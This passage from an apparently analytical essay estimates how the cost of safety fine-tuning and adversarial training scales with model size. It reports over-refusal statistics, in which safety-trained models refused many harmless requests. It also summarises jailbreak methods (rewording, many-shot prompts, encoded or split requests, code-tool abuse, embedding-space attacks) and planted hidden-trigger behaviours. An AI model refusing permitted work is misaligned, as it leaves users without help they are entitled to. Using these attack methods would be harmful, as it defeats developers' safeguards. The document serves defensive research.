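When the training data contained only refusals, 256 examples were enough to prevent nearly all harmful answers, and further examples mainly taught the model to refuse harmless requests. At 2,048 examples, the model answered only 16% of harmless requests. When the training data contained only reasons, over-refusal stayed roughly constant as the number of examples grew.

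The number of examples needed can therefore depend on both requirements together. Suppose a developer wants the model to comply with at most 6% of harmful requests and to answer at least 60% of these harmless ones. 256 examples are enough with reasons alone, but none of the tested amounts works with refusals alone, and adding data moves the model further from the goal.

Canale's pilot has no limit on over-refusal, because a model that must choose between two answers can't refuse. His exponents could differ with such a limit. The Llama 3 comparison suggests that the limit would favor larger models, since they distinguish better between harmful and harmless requests. Meta's researchers also taught their models this distinction by training them on helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These harmless examples count toward the data needed for safety.

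### Choosing which examples to label

Meta's researchers found in their Llama 3 experiments that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity. In an extreme case, Google Research replaced about 100,000 crowdworker labels for a safety classifier with about 250 to 450 expert labels (*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, August 2025).

In each round, the method finds examples near the boundary between the two classes, where the current model has trouble, and experts label them. After five or six rounds, a model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with the experts 55% to 65% better than one trained on crowdsourced labels. Google reports that its production systems have used up to 10,000 times less training data with equal or better quality.

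The same idea also reduces the data that robust image classifiers need. But the new labels in the Google comparison are both better chosen and more accurate, so it doesn't separate the two effects. Each expert label also takes more skilled work, so a 200-fold cut in labels doesn't mean a 200-fold cut in cost.

Google also tested a smaller model, but the 55% to 65% gain is for the 3.25-billion-parameter one, and two sizes would be weak evidence of a trend anyway. Canale's exponents are a more useful comparison. In his pilot, ten times as many parameters reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about 3 for dispositions and 11 for false answers. Google reduced the number by a factor of more than 200 without a larger model, by choosing and labelling examples more carefully. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a developer short of labels might gain more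 from better data than from a bigger model.

### Fixed tests and new kinds of request

A low failure rate on a fixed set of questions is not yet robust generalization, because nobody has adapted those questions to the model. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of harmful requests, and an attacker can reword each request 100 times. If each version has an independent 1% chance of working, the attacker succeeds with 63% of the requests. (These numbers are invented.)

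The studies also differ in how far their tests are from the training data. Canale tested on questions, or whole categories of questions, that weren't in the training data, but kept the same two-choice format. A model could partly learn the format instead of the behaviour, and he didn't test free-form answers. The sycophancy test is narrower than its 2,000 items suggest, because they are variations on only 55 questions.

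Bianchi and colleagues built their training examples from requests that people had written to provoke a chatbot, and tested on harmful requests from other sources, including hate speech and dangerous household advice. Separately, they trained some models on questions, such as asking what the worst insult is, and others on instructions, such as compiling a list of the worst insults. The models trained on questions complied more often with harmful instructions, even though the two forms ask for the same thing.

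The wording of a test can hide unsafe behavior. Even models without any safety training gave safe answers when asked whether they agreed with a hateful claim, but they wrote an argument for the same claim when told to. Bianchi and colleagues left out deliberate attacks and expect that skilled attackers would get past the safety training. Among the experiments on how the number of examples needed changes with model size, only the Pythia data include an attack tailored to each model, and those models had trained on the same type of attack.

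Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests that new kinds of request often need their own examples. Safety training in English didn't carry over easily to other languages, so the researchers collected safety data for each one. To defend against long prompts filled with examples of unsafe answers, they trained the model on prompts of the same kind. This largely neutralized the attack, even when the prompt contained 256 examples.

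Larger models also weren't safer against every kind of misuse. When testers tried to get Llama 3 to abuse a tool for running code, the 405-billion-parameter version complied with 10.4% of the malicious prompts, compared with 3.8% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

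## How should a safety fine-tuning budget change with model size?

A larger model usually needs fewer safety examples but more compute for each one. Its safety fine-tuning budget can shrink if people write or label the examples, but will probably grow if a program finds them by attacking the model. Measurements on attacked text classifiers give a rough idea of the size of these changes.

### The cost for a model ten times as large

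If fine-tuning takes $n$ examples, the total cost is

$$\text{cost}=n\,(a+t)$$

where $a$ is the cost of obtaining one example and $t$ is the cost of the compute to train on it. Part of $a$ is human work, which costs about the same whatever the size of the model. The rest is the search for changes that fool the model. Every attempt means running the model, so search gets more expensive as the model grows.

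Searching for attacks can take most of the compute in adversarial training. When He, Lin and colleagues (2026) followed Howe and colleagues' recipe on three language models in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, updating the weights took less than 3% of the compute.

Let $h$ be the cost of human work per example and $c$ the cost of all compute per example, for both search and training. With Canale's exponents for the Spam task, a model $k$ times as large costs

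$$n\left(h\,k^{-0.42}+c\,k^{0.60}\right)$$

where $n$, $h$ and $c$ are the small model's values. For $k=10$, the human work falls to 38% (30% to 49%) and the compute rises fourfold (2.6 to 6.0 times). The table applies this to a small model that needs 10,000 examples with $0.10 of compute each. The prices are invented, and the ranges combine the ends of the two 95% intervals.

| Source of examples | Human work per example | Small model | Model ten times as large |
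|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $5.00 | $51,000 | $23,000 ($18,000 to $31,000) |
| Crowdworkers | $0.50 | $6,000 | $5,900 ($4,100 to $8,500) |
| Automatic search | none | $1,000 | $4,000 ($2,600 to $6,000) |

The larger model is cheaper if human work per example costs more than about 5 times the small model's compute per example. Given the intervals, this threshold could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 times.

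Some companies might instead set aside a fixed percentage of pretraining compute for safety. All Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so a model ten times larger uses ten times as much pretraining compute, and the share needed for safety falls to 40% of its earlier value (26% to 60%). A fixed percentage would provide 2.5 times as much safety compute as necessary. If the larger model also trained on ten times as much text, pretraining compute would grow a hundredfold and the share needed would fall to about 4% of its earlier value, assuming the extra text didn't change the number of safety examples needed.

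These exponents come from small classifiers and one kind of attack. In Canale's pilot on chatbot behaviours, a model ten times larger needed about the same compute as the smaller one to correct false answers, but perhaps 7 times as much to correct sycophancy. A developer therefore needs a separate estimate for each behaviour.

### How to measure the exponent

Developers can measure exponents for their own models, and it need not be expensive. Canale's pilot and its replication cost about $360 in cloud computing, including development. He proposes a fuller protocol:

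1. Take at least five sizes from one model family, covering a hundredfold range, with the same pretraining data and method.
2. Set a target with three limits: on unwanted answers, on refusals of harmless requests, and on the loss of general ability.
3. Train every size in the same way on amounts of data spaced evenly on a log scale, such as 32, 64 and 128 examples.
4. Test with kinds of attack that were not in the training data, and record the smallest amount of data that meets all three limits.
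5. Fit a separate exponent for each risk.

The log scale gives the same relative precision for a model that needs 100 examples as for one that needs 10,000.

Some runs never reach the target. If a run still fails after 4,096 examples, the developer knows only that it needs more than that. Statisticians call such a result censored. Leaving these runs out would remove the hardest cases, and recording them as 4,096 would make them look easier than they are. Canale instead assumes that the logarithm of the number needed follows a straight line in $\ln N$, where $N$ is the parameter count, plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the line predicts $m$ for a certain size, the probability of failing at 128 examples and succeeding at 256 is

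$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln 256-m}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln 128-m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The probability of still failing at 4,096 is $1-\Phi\left((\ln 4096-m)/\sigma\right)$. The fit chooses the line and the $\sigma$ that make all the observed results most likely.

Estimating the exponent precisely is harder. With five sizes over a hundredfold range, its 95% margin of error is about $0.87\sigma$, so a margin of 0.1 requires knowing the number of examples at each size to within about 11%. The Spam runs had a $\sigma$ of 0.59, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.8. With that much scatter, five sizes would give a margin of about 0.5, and the estimate for a tenfold larger model could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction.

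An attacker of fixed strength may find a smaller share of a stronger model's failures, which would make large models seem to need less safety fine-tuning than they do. Canale therefore recommends repeating the measurement with an attacker whose strength increases with the model's. His own two studies used reduced versions of the protocol that left out this step.

### Why small models can give estimates that are too low

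A safety budget usually covers several kinds of failure, and the cost of fixing each may grow at a different rate. If each cost follows its own power law, the total is

$$B(N)=\sum_r b_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

where $b_r$ sets the cost of risk $r$ and $\alpha_r$ is its exponent. On a log-log plot, the slope of the total at any size is the average of the $\alpha_r$, weighted by each risk's share of the cost at that size. As the model grows, the risks with the largest exponents take up a larger share, so the slope rises. Canale proves that a straight line fitted to small models must then underestimate the cost at every larger size, unless all the exponents are equal.

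As an invented example, suppose that at 1 billion parameters, fixing one risk costs $900 and fixing another costs $100, and that these costs grow with model size with exponents of 0.3 and 1.2. A developer who measures the total cost at 1 and 10 billion parameters gets an exponent of 0.53.

| Parameters | First risk | Second risk | Actual total | Total predicted from the first two sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
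| 1 billion | $900 | $100 | $1,000 | |
| 10 billion | $1,800 | $1,600 | $3,400 | |
| 100 billion | $3,600 | $25,000 | $29,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 trillion | $7,100 | $398,000 | $405,000 | $39,000 |

The second risk accounts for a tenth of the data the smallest model needs and nearly all of the data the largest needs. Fitting a separate exponent to each risk would have revealed the problem at 10 billion parameters. But a single behaviour can also be a mixture, since false answers about medicine and about history might respond differently to training. Canale therefore recommends reporting the slope between the two largest sizes alongside the overall fit. In his pilot, the slopes rose with size. If some failures level off or disappear in larger models, the theorem doesn't apply, and estimates from small models can also be too high.

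### Costs the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the examples and compute needed to correct known failures, for a fixed target and threat model. It omits testing, which took 45% to 71% of the GPU time in Canale's pilot for models with at least 3 billion parameters. If training took the rest, total GPU time was about 1.8 to 3.4 times the training time. A developer who tests less often would use less GPU time.

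More capable models may also need stricter targets, because their failures can do more harm. In the best case of Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound for robust learning, the number of examples is inversely proportional to the allowed error. If safety fine-tuning followed the same rule, halving the allowed failure rate would double the number of examples. A tenfold larger model would no longer need fewer examples than the small model once its target was about 2.6 times as strict as the small model's (2.0 to 3.3). With a target ten times as strict, it would need 3.8 times as many examples and 40 times as much compute as the small model.

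New kinds of attack can also offset the saving in examples. Even the largest classifiers tested by Howe and colleagues were not reliably robust when the attack string moved to the beginning of the text. It is therefore safest to assume that an unfamiliar kind of attack needs a full set of new examples. If a larger model had to resist 2.6 times as many unrelated kinds of attack, perhaps because it can use more tools, the saving would disappear.

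The cost of failures nobody has found is the hardest to estimate. One way to estimate how many there are is to plant some failures and see how many an audit catches. If the audit finds 40 of 50 planted failures (80%) and 80 real ones, there are probably about 100 real failures, of which 20 remain hidden. Canale warns that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, so the true number could be higher. Adding examples of known failures may not fix the hidden ones, as in his test of a planted behaviour with an unknown trigger. Money for hidden failures should therefore go first to finding them.

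### Cheaper attacks in embedding space

When searching for harmful strings takes most of the compute, a faster search saves more than a smaller training set. The search is slow because the program has to try many replacement tokens. Gradually adjusting the tokens' embeddings, the numbers that represent them inside the model, is faster, and ALUM does this in pretraining.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) attacks the embeddings directly. For each harmful request, the method takes ten gradient steps that make a harmful answer more likely, while keeping every token's embedding within a small distance of its original value. It then trains the model to refuse the altered request. One version also mixes in ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

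One such attack took about 1/128 as much computation as an attack in R2D2, an earlier training method that searches over tokens, and the whole training took 1/299 as much as R2D2's. The resulting models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, were also much harder to attack with ordinary text, although the test used only 40 harmful requests. They refused fewer harmless requests than the R2D2 model, which often refused harmless questions whose grammar resembled that of the harmful ones.

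The comparison by He and colleagues is closer to the Pythia experiments. They trained film-review classifiers with a token search, with attacks on the embeddings, and with attacks on the activations in a later layer. The last three columns show how often a gradient-guided text attack succeeded after training.

| Model | Compute per step, token search relative to embedding attacks | Token search | Embedding attacks | Later-layer attacks |
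|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 5 times | 19% | 19% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 4 times | 35% | 35% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 20 times | 58% | 8% | 2% |

If the number of steps stayed the same, these savings would at least offset the estimated fourfold rise in compute for a tenfold larger model. The token search might have done better with more rounds.

Training against attacks that take less compute doesn't always protect the model, though. On the task of comparing two passwords, the text attack still succeeded 88% of the time after later-layer training, and training with the token search gave the best protection. He and colleagues suggest that the gradual changes are a poor match for attack strings about as long as the input. They also tried to save compute by searching on a copy of the model with some neurons removed and training only a small added module.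 This cut compute per step by another 30% on average, but raised the attack's success rate on Llama from 2% to 15%.

Why should training on altered embeddings protect against altered text? Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study this in a simplified transformer that learns regression tasks from $N$ demonstrations. A matrix $W$ turns each input into its embedding. Training changes the embeddings by up to $\varepsilon$, while the attacker changes the last $M$ inputs by up to $\rho$. Multiplying by $W$ turns the attacker's change into a change in the embedding, which is the kind of change the model has trained against. Their bound is

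$$\text{robust error}\le C_1\,\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i s_i^4}{s_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}+C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and the singular values $s_i$ measure how much $W$ stretches inputs in different directions. A larger $\varepsilon$ in training lowers the bound. If every $s_i$ equals 1, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 2 divides the first term by 17. But $C_2$ doesn't shrink, and training with a different $\varepsilon$ can also change $W$, so the bound suggests why the method works without predicting how well. A real attacker also swaps whole words instead of changing inputs slightly.

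Safety training that takes little compute can still make a model less useful. In Fu and Wang's experiments on six chatbots, embedding training took less than 17 minutes per model. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it cut the success rate of a gradient-guided attack from 71% to 21%. But the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older model fell from 91% to 77% for Qwen2.5, and from 91% to 16% for Mistral. A developer who limits capability loss would have to reject the Mistral result. Penalizing uneven singular values, as the bound suggests, kept Mistral's share higher, at 29%, but made the 8-billion-parameter Llama model less useful than before.

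### Sharing the cost across tasks

Adversarial pretraining moves part of the cost to a stage that many tasks share, although each new task still needs some examples. Whether this saves money depends on the number of tasks. Suppose ordinary pretraining costs $10 million and each adversarial step takes 1.5 times as long, as it did with ALUM. Recovering the extra $5 million would take about 220 tasks, even if each task saved the full $23,000 for expert examples in the first table. Using attacks only near the end of pretraining would lower this number, if it worked as well.

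More varied examples can help without any change to pretraining, as they did for Tamber and colleagues' search models. For a chatbot, a second example of a familiar attack may help much less than a first example in a new language or format.

### A separate classifier

A developer can also leave the main model alone and train a smaller classifier to block harmful requests. The classifier doesn't have to grow with the main model, so the compute needed to train it on each example can stay constant. However, running the classifier adds a small amount of compute to every request, and a classifier much weaker than the main model might miss harmful requests that only the main model can understand.

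Some classifiers need no training examples for a new rule because they are general language models that read a written policy with each message and decide whether the message breaks it. Developers can change the rules by editing the policy. In its 2025 documentation for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model of this kind, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that reading the policy for every message takes considerable time and compute. If 20,000 expert labels cost $100,000 and the policy-reading model costs $0.001 more per message than a trained classifier, the trained classifier becomes cheaper after 100 million messages, provided the rules haven't changed by then.

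### A reserve for quick updates

Developers can reserve money to respond to new attacks, since they can't buy examples of an attack before it exists. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of response on six methods of getting chatbots to answer harmful requests, such as writing the request in code or spreading it over several messages. For each method, they gave the defence one successful example, and a language model wrote 1,000 similar attacks with other harmful goals. They then used these attacks and harmless requests to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter classifier that screens user messages.

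Averaged over three chatbots, this cut the success rate of the same attacks by a factor of more than 240. Against new variants, such as a different code, the factor was more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, perhaps partly because the classifier had trained on requests from the same collection as the test requests. The fine-tuned classifier also did better on new variants than a simpler defence that blocked messages matching certain text patterns.

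The single example is therefore the start of a much larger training set, and Peng and colleagues found that generating more attacks greatly improved the defence. Generated attacks are cheap compared with expert examples. Even at $0.10 each, 1,000 would cost $100 per new kind of attack, so most of the reserve would probably go to monitoring and staff who can respond quickly.

The experiment used one size of classifier, so it doesn't show how the reserve should change with model size. It also assumes that the developer can recognize a harmful answer after the chatbot has given it. Because the first attackers still succeed, quick updates are a poor substitute for advance training where a single harmful answer could do great damage.
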